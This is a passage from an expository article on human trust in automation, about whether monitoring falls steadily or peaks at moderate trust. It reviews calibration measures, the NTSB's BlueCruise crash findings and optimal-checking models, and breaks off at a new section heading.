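# Does Attention Rise and Fall with Trust in Automation? Overtrust, Calibrated Trust and the Inverted-U Question

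## Trust, monitoring and the possible shapes of their relationship

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine that does part of a job for them, such as an autopilot, a factory process controller or a self-steering car. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it since the 1980s, largely because supervisors of such machines have to notice failures. A common expectation is that supervisors watch a machine less the more they trust it. Monitoring may fall steadily as trust rises, or the relationship may take another shape.

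A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 involved a driver who looked at the road too little. He was travelling at about 75 miles per hour in a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The car hit a Honda that was standing in its lane and killed the Honda's driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford driver spent most of the last five seconds looking at the central screen, where navigation directions would have appeared. His glances at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds in the report's factual account and about one second in its analysis, and the last glance took 0.2 seconds. The road was lit, and the Honda had been in plain view for about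 twelve seconds.

The agency attributed his behaviour to overreliance and complacency. It inferred this from his glances, earlier warnings to look at the road, and evidence that he understood the system's limits. It never interviewed him, so we can only guess how much he trusted the car.

Too much monitoring also causes problems, though less visible ones. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust scanned driving-related areas more often than drivers with high trust did, and they reported a heavier mental workload. A driver who keeps rechecking an unchanged status light is also not looking at the road. The right amount of monitoring depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a missed failure would do.

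The shape of the relationship matters to anyone trying to change trust. Suppose a carmaker adds a display that explains the car's manoeuvres, and wary drivers come to trust the car more. If attention always falls as trust rises, the display makes them less attentive. If attention peaks at moderate trust, the display makes them watch more closely at first, and their attention falls only if their trust rises past that point. An instructor who reassures a nervous trainee faces the same uncertainty.

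### Trust, reliance and monitoring

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the classic definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter because someone who has nothing to lose, or who already knows what the machine will do, has no need to trust it.

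Reliance, by contrast, is the act of using an automated system or acting on its output. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) cites people who reported high trust but chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload.

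Monitoring is a separate behaviour from reliance. It means looking at or checking an automated system, or the raw information it works from, to catch its errors. A driver who uses BlueCruise while watching the road is both relying on the system and monitoring.

Trust, reliance and monitoring diverged in *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), which gave drivers secondary tasks while they used automated lane keeping under real road conditions. The drivers became immersed in those tasks, especially writing, so they were relying on the system and doing little to monitor it. Yet their comments were sceptical, and they reported less trust as the task grew more complicated. The paper treats the immersed gaze as a sign of trust, which is hard to reconcile with what the drivers said. A simpler explanation is that writing requires visual attention whether or not the driver trusts the car. Even during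 these tasks, most drivers looked up as the car approached a curve.

Researchers often treat gaze as a sign of trust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, list eye tracking among the established measures of trust, on the reasoning that people who look at an automated system more often trust it less. This shortcut may be reasonable for other purposes, but it cannot show the shape of the relationship because it assumes that one falls as the other rises. Testing that assumption requires measuring trust and monitoring separately. *How Can I Trust You?* reports trust ratings, the number of times drivers switched the automation off, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the driving task or at another activity.

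### How researchers measure attention

Asking people how attentive they were is of limited use. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". The car's driver-monitoring camera also classified him as attentive in the final five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

Most studies use eye trackers, which record where a person's gaze falls many times a second. Software picks out the fixations, moments when the gaze stays nearly still, and assigns each to an area of interest: a region of the scene such as the road, a mirror or a display. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, use three common measures:

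- Fixation duration is the time the gaze rests on an area, here as a share of the whole period.
- Fixation count is the number of fixations that land on the area, here as a share of all fixations.
- Time to first fixation is the delay between the start of a scene and the first fixation on the area.

The total time a driver spends looking at a display, the number of glances and the length of each glance need not agree. Suppose that in one minute Ana looks at a display once for six seconds, while Ben looks at it twelve times for half a second each. Both spend a tenth of the minute on the display, but only Ana goes six seconds without seeing the road. Long glances matter for safety. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and crashed more often. After glances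 shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. UN rules for partial automation also address long glances, requiring a warning once the driver has looked away for five seconds without a break.

Time to first fixation falls as attention rises, because a driver who is attending closely to the mirror will look at it sooner. If attention peaked at moderate trust, this measure would dip there.

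Laboratories also define a look differently. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, counted a look once the gaze had rested on an area for 100 milliseconds, whereas *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) set the threshold at 120 milliseconds. The same recording can therefore yield different counts under the two thresholds.

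Some studies instead measure monitoring frequency, the number of times a person inspects the system or its inputs in a given period. In on-screen tasks, researchers can count requests for more information, such as clicks that open the raw data behind a recommendation. Kohn and colleagues classify this double-checking as verification. The purpose of a deliberate request is clearer than that of a glance, but people also consider the time or effort it takes. Kohn and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants lost 30 seconds for each check, so someone who skipped a check may simply have been short of time.

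### When a look counts as monitoring

Looking at something counts as monitoring only if it can give the person information about the automated system or the task it is performing. The San Antonio driver's screen could show him the way to a charging station, but not that his car had failed to react to a stationary Honda. Even looking straight ahead is weak evidence of monitoring on its own. In a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the car's camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the line of sight.

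Whether attention appears to rise or fall with trust can depend on where people's gaze is measured. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* correlated people's trust with where they looked near a crosswalk. While crossing in front of automated cars that drove in a normal style, people with more trust spent less time looking at the approaching cars (a correlation of −0.34) and more time looking at the crosswalk and the buildings beyond it (0.38). Recording only their gaze at the crosswalk might have suggested that attention rises with trust. The negative correlation is the relevant one for monitoring, because a wary pedestrian needs to check the cars.

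Glances at displays inside a car are harder to classify as monitoring or inattention. Nkusi and colleagues tested two groups of drivers in a simulated automated car. For one group, the car handled every situation until a planned failure at the end. For the other, it regularly announced that it had reached a limit and handed back control, and these drivers trusted it less. Both groups kept their eyes off the road for about a fifth of the time, but the less trusting group looked more at the instrument cluster, which displayed whether the automation was available. Measuring only eyes-off-road time can miss this difference in monitoring, because it counts checks of the instrument cluster as inattention.

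The tablet that Cai and colleagues mounted in their simulator raises the same difficulty. They grouped it with secondary tasks in their hypothesis, but it displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks, the status of the automation and a rating of how well the car perceived its surroundings. A driver looking at it might have been distracted or supervising the automation.

Kohn and colleagues point out that glances are informative only while trust in the automation is relevant. Once drivers have taken back control, they need to watch the road whether or not they trust the automation.

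### Five candidate shapes

The table below uses invented numbers. Each row shows how many times drivers look at the road or a status display in ten minutes. The drivers rate their trust in the car from 1 (none) to 7 (complete).

| Shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight decline | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Decline that steepens | 20 | 19 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
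| Decline that flattens | 20 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Inverted U | 8 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| No dependable relationship | 12 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 12 |

In a straight decline, each extra point of trust reduces the number of looks by the same amount. In a decline that steepens, drivers keep watching through most of the trust scale and stop abruptly near the top. In a decline that flattens, monitoring falls most at low trust, and little remains by the time trust is high. All three are monotonic, meaning that they never change direction. In the inverted U, monitoring climbs to a peak at a trust rating of 4 and then drops. The numbers in the last row rise and fall irregularly, and another group of drivers would produce a different pattern.

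The practical advice differs from row to row. Raising a wary driver's trust from 2 to 4 reduces looks by six under the straight decline, by three if the decline steepens and by eight if it flattens. Under the inverted U, it adds five looks. Raising trust from 5 to 7 reduces looks by thirteen under the inverted U and by eleven under the steepening decline, but by only two if the decline flattens. If there is no dependable relationship, a designer who wants more monitoring should adjust workload, warnings or the task itself rather than trust. A rating of 7 is overtrust only if the driver trusts the system beyond what it can do.

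An inverted U would mean that people who distrust a machine watch it less, which seems odd. One possible explanation is that they switch it off. Lee and See note that operators can observe automation that carries out actions, such as running a pump, only while they are relying on it. People who distrust such a system may therefore look at it less because it is off, even though they are no less vigilant. Nkusi and colleagues analysed gaze only while the automation was active, which excludes this kind of disengagement from their results.

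A correlation is not enough to tell the rows apart. The three declines have the same end points, so a study that compared only very low and very high trust could not distinguish them. A straight line fitted to the inverted-U row also slopes downward, by one look per point of trust, so a negative correlation does not rule out a peak. The range of trust in the sample also matters. If every participant gives a rating of 4 or more, the inverted U yields 18, 15, 9 and 2 looks and the steepening decline yields 16, 13, 8 and 2, which would be impossible to tell apart in real, noisy data.

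"Non-linear" is an unhelpful word here because it fits the steepening decline, the flattening decline and the inverted U, and only the inverted U has a peak. Researchers often look for a bend by adding the square of trust to a regression, but a bend does not by itself show that the curve changes direction within the range of the data. Lee and See use the word for a feedback loop between trust and reliance over time, which does not involve a peak in attention. An operator who trusts the automation slightly more switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier one stays with manual control and may grow warier still. Cai and colleagues also predicted a non-linear relationship. They expected attention to areas such as the mirror and speedometer to fall as trust rose, with larger shifts at high trust, which is the steepening decline in the table.

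## How overtrust and undertrust are told apart

A researcher has to know both what a car can do and how the driver rates it to tell whether the driver overtrusts it. Calibration is the researchers' term for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In 1987 Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's trust in computerised decision aids, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. By 1994 "calibration" had two meanings. Bauhs and Cooke compared a system's reliability with how far people relied on it, while Lee and Moray compared its capability with how far people trusted it. In Bauhs and Cooke's experiment, information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take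 its advice. The information therefore improved calibration by Lee and Moray's definition, but did little to improve it by Bauhs and Cooke's own.

In 2004, Lee and See adopted the version based on trust and drew it as a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust and many later writers call undertrust.

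Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For example, a user might rate their trust in three route planners as 5, 5 and 6 out of 7 when the planners are right 60%, 80% and 99% of the time. The ratings barely change although capability varies widely, so at least one of them is probably wrong. Lee and See cite experiments in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed little.

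Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust a car to stay in its lane but not to brake for a stationary vehicle. A driver with low functional specificity trusts the whole car to the same degree. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows short-term changes, such as heavy rain obscuring a camera, and low when trust reflects only the long-run average. If drivers rate their overall trust in the car only once, at the end of a drive, the rating cannot capture either kind of specificity.

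### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust corresponds to misuse of automation, and undertrust to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation, and *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes disuse as under-use. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the ship's navigation system malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

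Lee and See propose that overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse. Some later writers draw a closer link. According to *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, misuse occurs when people overtrust automation. If that is a definition, every case of misuse proves overtrust, without any need to ask operators how much they trusted the automation.

Inferring trust from reliance is unsafe because reliance does not depend on trust alone, and Parasuraman and Riley warn that large individual differences make reliance hard to predict. A nurse with six alarms sounding may accept a pump setting she doubts, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may fly a short trip by hand to avoid setting it up. An observer would record the nurse's choice as misuse and the pilot's as disuse, although both may have judged the automation correctly.

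Overtrust can also exist without misuse. Someone who would accept any answer from a system does no visible harm as long as all its answers are right.

### Why a rating of 6 can be too high or too low

Suppose Priya rates her trust in a system at 6 out of 7. That rating looks like overtrust if the system makes 300 errors in a thousand cases, but it may be undertrust if the system makes only one.

These verdicts depend on an unstated rule for converting ratings into percentages. One rule spreads the seven ratings evenly between 0% and 100%, so a 6 means about 83%. Another starts the scale at 50%, because tossing a coin would answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, so a 6 means about 92%. Both rules give the same verdicts on Priya's two systems. But if a system is right 88% of the time, a rating of 6 counts as undertrust under the first rule and overtrust under the second, and her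 answer gives no reason to prefer either rule.

Trust questionnaires also measure more than expected accuracy. Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust: what the automation does, how it works, and why its designers built it. Priya might expect correct answers and still give a middling trust rating because she doesn't know how the system produces them.

Most researchers avoid the conversion. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on attempts to calibrate trust. The most common method was to compare ratings of a more reliable system with ratings of a less reliable one, and to count trust as calibrated if the more reliable system scored higher. This test is only relative, so people pass if they give 5.5 to a system that is right 60% of the time and 6 to one that is right 90% of the time, even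 though they may badly overtrust the worse system.

Other researchers correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, which Wischnewski and colleagues cite, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) measured how much each user's trust changed when the automation's reliability changed. This measure is close to Lee and See's resolution. However, Merritt and colleagues warned that a user whose trust changes a great deal may be overreacting.

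A researcher needs an absolute standard to say that a particular person trusts a particular system too much. Researchers use three: the choice most likely to succeed, the system's true reliability, and the person's own opinion of their calibration.

### Comparing chances of success with the choice made

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, do without ratings. Their method applies when a person can either leave a task to the automation or do it by hand, and it uses four probabilities:

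- *P*_auto is the chance that the automation succeeds.
- *P*_trust is the person's estimate of that chance, which Okamura and Yamada treat as trust.
- *P*_man is the chance that the person succeeds by hand.
- *P̂*_man is the person's estimate of their own chance, or self-confidence.

In principle, overtrust is simply *P*_trust > *P*_auto. Since *P*_trust is hard to measure, Okamura and Yamada substitute a pair of conditions:

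Overtrust: *P*_trust > *P̂*_man and *P*_man > *P*_auto

Undertrust: *P*_trust < *P̂*_man and *P*_man < *P*_auto

A person's belief about the automation is inferred from their behaviour. Someone who hands over the task presumably thinks the automation is more likely to succeed than they are. Data about the task show whether that belief is correct. On this criterion, overtrust means choosing the automation when working by hand would have been more accurate.

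They tested the criterion online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and examining the photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout. Participants who examined the photographs themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time. The software classified participants as overtrusting if they chose the drone in the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Four of the five groups then received a warning.

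The analysis covered 116 people. Those who received no warnings inspected 15% of the checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those shown the warning "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. They also distinguished potholes from undamaged road better than the unwarned group, though overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

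The criterion needs no questionnaire and can be applied while people work. But it detects a mismatch only when the mismatch leads to the less accurate choice, and it can misclassify low self-confidence as overtrust. The invented cases below give all four probabilities as percentages.

| Person | *P*_trust | *P*_auto | *P̂*_man | *P*_man | Direct comparison | Choice | Verdict from choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
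| Chloe | 90 | 50 | 75 | 85 | Overtrust | Automation | Overtrust |
| Daniel | 70 | 50 | 75 | 75 | Overtrust | By hand | No mismatch |
| Esi | 80 | 95 | 75 | 75 | Undertrust | Automation | No mismatch |
| Farid | 70 | 70 | 60 | 80 | Calibrated | Automation | Overtrust |

Daniel overestimates the automation by 20 percentage points but works by hand because he rates himself even higher. Esi underestimates it by 15 points but uses it anyway. Farid judges the automation correctly but misjudges his own skill, so warning him to trust the automation less would be bad advice.

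People may also choose automation because it is quicker. Okamura and Yamada asked participants to inspect 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. They estimated that flying to each checkpoint took 10 seconds, and inspecting it took 15 seconds by hand or 10 by drone. Inspecting all 22 by hand would have taken 550 seconds, so anyone who wanted to finish had to use the drone at least eight times. Okamura and Yamada reply that the warned participants switched to manual inspection despite the delay. Time pressure is therefore unlikely to explain all the reliance on the drone, but the unwarned participants may still have used it because they wanted to finish, not because they trusted it.

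For such cases, Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *P*_man by a coefficient below 1 to represent reluctance to do the task by hand. If a person is 86% accurate by hand and the drone is right half the time, using the drone makes sense only if the coefficient is below about 0.58. This is reasonable, but someone has to estimate the coefficient for each person and task.

### Comparing an estimate with the true figure

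A more direct method is to ask people how many cases out of a hundred the system will get right. If Priya answers 90 and the true figure is 70, she overestimates it by 20 points. Because both numbers are percentages, comparing them gives the size of the error as well as its direction. This fits *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, which defines calibration as the difference between a system's believed and actual trustworthiness.

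Some evidence links trust to estimates of reliability. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes a computer model of people deciding whether to use an automated assistant in a visual search. The model's internal estimate of the assistant's reliability mirrored people's subjective ratings.

Still, an estimate of reliability is a belief, whereas trust is an attitude. Two passengers may both expect a car to complete 99 journeys in 100 without trouble, but only one may feel comfortable putting a child in it. The estimate doesn't include how much trouble on the remaining journey would matter to each passenger.

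Judging trust against a system's true reliability is also a problem, because users know only the cases they have seen. If a system is right 90% of the time, about one user in eight will see no failures in their first twenty uses. A user who then puts its reliability near 100% is wrong, but has drawn a fair conclusion from the evidence. Users of more reliable systems learn even less from experience. After a hundred uses, about 37% of people with a 99% reliable system will have seen no failures, and with a 99.9% reliable system the share is about 90%.

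An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If Okamura and Yamada's drone flew equally often in sunshine and storms, it would be right 70% of the time overall. Someone who answered "70%" would appear calibrated while overestimating the drone by 20 points in storms and underestimating it by 20 in sunshine. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about each condition separately, if they know which conditions matter.

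### Asking people whether their trust is right

The easiest method is to ask people to assess their own calibration. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5, including whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Rehman did not record what type of system each person chose or measure how well it performed.

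Trust and self-assessed calibration were closely related, with a standardised coefficient of 0.631. Rehman calls this perceived calibration and offers a second reading, that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. That reading is hard to dismiss because actual calibration has no fixed relationship with trust. The users who trust a system most are the worst calibrated if the system is poor and the best calibrated if it is excellent.

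Self-assessment misses overtrusting users, the people a safety researcher most wants to find, because a user who knew their trust was excessive would presumably lower it. A low score also doesn't show whether someone suspects they trust the system too much or too little. Self-assessment is still useful for measuring whether people feel any need to reconsider their trust, and Rehman notes that mistaken confidence in one's calibration could sustain overreliance.

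*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that a looser assessment reveals more than objective measurement about how, why and when people use automation. For example, it describes a driver as well calibrated if they prepare to take over because they expect the car to request it. Distrust of a car that drives safely and legally is one of its examples of poor calibration. Both judgements are sensible, but an observer still needs to know how the car performs to make them.

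### Is calibration the right goal?

Some researchers think calibration is too narrow a goal for automation that works with people rather than for them. In calibration, people adjust their trust to a system whose capability is taken as given. A team that includes capable automation might gain more if the automation also adjusted to people's goals and helped to settle conflicts between them. This is a fair criticism of calibration as a complete design philosophy, but responsive automation still fails sometimes, and whoever supervises it needs some idea of how often. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) keeps the alignment of trust and trustworthiness as the goal but treats it as something that changes over time.

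In *Designing AI for Appropriation Will Calibrate Trust*, Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023) argue that designers will struggle to calibrate trust directly because so many interacting factors can raise or lower it. They would first let people use a system according to their own intentions and, as the title indicates, expect calibration to follow. They therefore object mainly to the method of direct calibration, rather than to the goal of calibrated trust.

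Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, criticise the assumption that "ideal users" will judge trustworthiness perfectly if they have enough information. People differ in ability and motivation, and even technically sound explanations can produce harmful overtrust. The drone experiment supports this criticism, since the unwarned participants could see the reliability falling and mostly kept choosing the drone. This is evidence against the idea that displaying a system's reliability is enough to calibrate trust, but calibration is still needed as a standard, because without one there would be no grounds for calling those participants' choices a problem.

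Mehrotra and colleagues argue that people whose trust is appropriate can keep both a system's potential and its limits in mind, which should reduce misuse and disuse. Just raising trust would be a worse goal. Wischnewski and colleagues had to exclude many healthcare papers that aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

### Trust level and trust mismatch in a study of one system

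A curve of attention against trust can't show by itself which people overtrust a system and which undertrust it, because that depends on how far their trust departs from the system's capability. Suppose that everyone in an experiment drives the same simulated car, and that its capability corresponds to 5 on a seven-point trust scale. Subtracting 5 from each rating gives the mismatch between trust and capability, so a 7 becomes +2 and a 4 becomes −1. Plotting attention against mismatch instead of trust moves the curve five points to the left but doesn't change its shape. The ratings and eye-tracking data would look the same if the car's capability corresponded to 3 or to 7.

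A bend at high ratings therefore does not show where overtrust begins. In the steepening decline, monitoring falls fastest between ratings of 5 and 7. If the correct rating for the car is 3, everyone in that range overtrusts it. But if the correct rating is 7, nobody in the sample overtrusts the car, and attention falls most sharply as trust approaches the correct level. Similarly, an inverted U that peaks at 4, the middle of the scale, does not show that 4 is calibrated trust, because a rating of 4 is undertrust if the car is nearly faultless.

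When capability varies, a person's level of trust does not by itself show the mismatch between trust and capability. In the simulator experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, the drivers whose car regularly handed back control trusted it less than the other group, but they may have been just as well calibrated. Okamura and Yamada's criterion can separate trust level from mismatch even in a study of one system, because it takes account of each person's skill. The same reliance on the same car may be sensible for a poor driver but a mistake for an expert. To find out whether attention follows trust or mismatch, a researcher can vary the system's reliability and include both trust and capability in the regression.

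Correctly identifying that a driver overtrusts a car does not show that the driver is complacent. A driver may greatly overestimate what the car can do and still watch the road closely, out of habit or fear of a fine. Judging whether that driver looks often enough requires a separate standard for monitoring, such as how often an ideal observer would check the road and the displays.

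## What models of monitoring predict

Models of monitoring predict how often an ideal observer would look, and some predict how looking changes with trust. If people can only watch the automation and correct its errors, they should look less as their trust rises. If they can also discard its output without checking it, looking may peak at intermediate trust.

### Missed failures and complacency

Researchers in the 1990s often inferred complacency from missed failures. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that even a perfect monitor misses some. Suppose an operator watches several displays, and a fault shows on one of them for ten seconds before it clears. If the best division of attention brings the operator back to that display every 12.5 seconds, the operator will miss one in five of these faults because they appear and clear between looks. The operator could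 catch more of them by looking there more often, but would then miss more faults on the other displays.

Complacency, on this view, means looking less often than the optimum. A careless operator may happen to catch every failure, and a careful one may miss several. In 2003 Moray described three types of monitor. A complacent monitor looks less often than the optimum, a sceptical monitor looks more often, and a "eutactic" monitor looks at the optimal rate. (Some papers print "eutectic", which is properly a word for alloys.)

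Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they write that to "claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when poor system design may be responsible. In the example above, the same operator would never miss a fault that stayed on the display for 15 seconds.

### An optimum for a flight simulation

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated an optimum in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the flight simulation from a 1993 experiment on complacency by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which participants have three equally important tasks. They use a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks between 2,000 and 3,000 gallons, and watch four engine gauges. Automation resets most abnormal gauge readings.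 When it fails to reset one, the participant has ten seconds to do so. After that, the gauge resets itself and the computer records a miss without telling the participant.

Bagheri and Jamieson had already repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker and 24 participants. The automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions for some people and 56.25% for others, and for the rest it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, so people had two failures to catch at the higher level and seven at the lower. People whose automation stayed at the higher level caught the smallest share of its failures and looked at the gauges least.

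To judge whether they looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson gave each task a cost between 0 and 1:

- For the gauges, the cost is the share of automation failures that the person misses.
- For the aircraft, it is the share of time spent outside the rectangle.
- For the fuel, it is the share of time spent outside the limits.

Each cost falls as the person looks at that task more often. To estimate how quickly, Bagheri and Jamieson ran pilot tests in which people looked at one part of the screen in time with a metronome. They assumed that each look takes a second, so the rates of looking at the gauges (*x*), the aircraft (*y*) and the fuel (*z*) can add up to at most one look per second:

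*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1

The optimum is the set of rates with the lowest total cost. With the more reliable automation, it was 0.232 looks per second at the gauges, 0.651 at the aircraft and 0.117 at the fuel. With the less reliable automation, it was 0.228, 0.654 and 0.118. An ideal participant would therefore look at the gauges every 4.3 to 4.4 seconds. Bagheri and Jamieson treat these rates as a reference point rather than a target, because real participants also have to look at the keyboard.

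The two optima are so close because the model scores each miss as a share of the task's failures. The failures come at random, so regular looks catch about the same share of them whether there are two or seven. But missing one failure out of two loses half of the task's total, while missing one out of seven loses only a seventh. If every missed failure counted the same, watching the reliable automation would bring less benefit, so the best rate of looking at it would be lower. The result therefore depends on the scoring rule, which is reasonable when the tasks are equally important. Bagheri and Jamieson also tested only two levels of reliability. If the rule is right, people with calibrated trust should watch reliable and unreliable automation equally often, and a graph of their attention against their trust would be flat.

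By this standard, the people with steadily reliable automation did look at the gauges too little. Bagheri and Jamieson still hesitate to call them complacent, because complacency is supposed to grow with long use of reliable automation. The cost of these participants' monitoring rose over the first three blocks but then fell, and by the eighth block they were monitoring about as well as everyone else. Their detection rate stayed low, so counting only misses would not have revealed this recovery.

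The recovery is a good argument against the idea that complacency builds up over time, but participants still looked too rarely in the first hour. The evidence for the recovery is also fairly weak. Across all conditions, the change in overall cost from block to block was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

Bagheri and Jamieson suggest another reason for the early shortage. Catching a failure rewards a person for looking, and people with reliable automation had only two failures to catch per block. Participants in every condition also tended to look at the aircraft too little and at the fuel too much. Both tasks were manual, so nobody could have been trusting automation too much on them, and some departures from an optimum evidently have nothing to do with trust.

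### A simple checking rule

A simpler model includes the number of failures. Aerossurance cites a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones in which operators weigh the lighter workload that comes from monitoring less against the risk of an automation failure. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show this trade-off.

Suppose that automation fails at random, λ times a minute on average, and that a failure continues until someone checks. Each check costs *k* in time and effort, and an undetected failure costs *h* per minute. A person who makes *f* evenly spaced checks a minute pays *kf* for checking. Failures begin, on average, halfway between two checks, so each one lasts 1/(2*f*) minutes before the person finds it. The total cost per minute is

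*C*(*f*) = *kf* + λ*h*/(2*f*)

More checking raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the slope, *k* − λ*h*/(2*f*²), is zero, which gives

*f* = √(*h*λ/2*k*)

Let *h* be 100 and *k* be 1. If the automation fails once every 50 minutes (λ = 0.02), the best rate is one check a minute. If it fails once every 200 minutes (λ = 0.005), the best rate is one check every two minutes, so making failures four times rarer only halves the checking. The formula is a good approximation as long as checks are much more frequent than failures. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan analysed the same trade-off in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963), assigning a cost to each check and to the time between a breakdown and its discovery.

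Trust affects monitoring through the person's belief about the failure rate λ. In the table below, the automation actually fails once every 50 minutes, but three people each apply the rule with a different belief about how often it fails.

| Monitor | Believed λ | Checks per minute | Cost of checking | Cost of undetected failures | Total cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
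| Eutactic | 0.02 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sceptical | 0.08 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The sceptical monitor loses as much as the complacent monitor, but an accident investigator would only learn of the complacent monitor's losses. Even the eutactic monitor takes half a minute on average to detect a failure.

A wrong belief about λ is only one reason people check too little. Innes-Jones distinguishes failing to perceive a risk from perceiving it and tolerating it. In the formula, a person who tolerates the risk has an accurate belief about λ but a low *h*, and might report only modest trust and still rarely check.

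Workload affects the best checking rate as much as trust does. If a busy period raises the penalty for each check from 1 to 4, the best rate falls from one check a minute to one every two minutes, the same drop as when failures become a quarter as frequent. A researcher who compared busy, trusting operators with idle, wary ones could easily mistake an effect of workload for an effect of trust.

The rule predicts less checking whenever a person expects fewer failures, but the shape of the relationship between trust and checking depends on how points on the trust scale translate into expected failures. The next table keeps *h* at 100 and *k* at 1 and uses a trust scale from 1 to 5. In one version, each extra point of trust removes two expected failures per 100 minutes, while in the other it halves the number of expected failures.

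| Trust rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, equal steps | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks per minute | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Expected failures, halving | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Checks per minute | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With equal steps, checking falls faster and faster as trust rises, while with halving it falls fast at first and then levels off. Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire which version applies, so they can't use this model to predict whether the decline steepens or flattens. The model does rule out a peak, because the square root of a falling number also falls.

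Research on alarms supports the predicted direction. Drnec and colleagues report that people monitor a system more often after it has repeatedly failed to raise an alarm. They also report that complacency tends to increase where the consequences are serious, which seems to contradict the rule, since a larger *h* should produce more checking. One possible explanation is that high-stakes workplaces are often busy, which also raises *k*.

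### The attentional account

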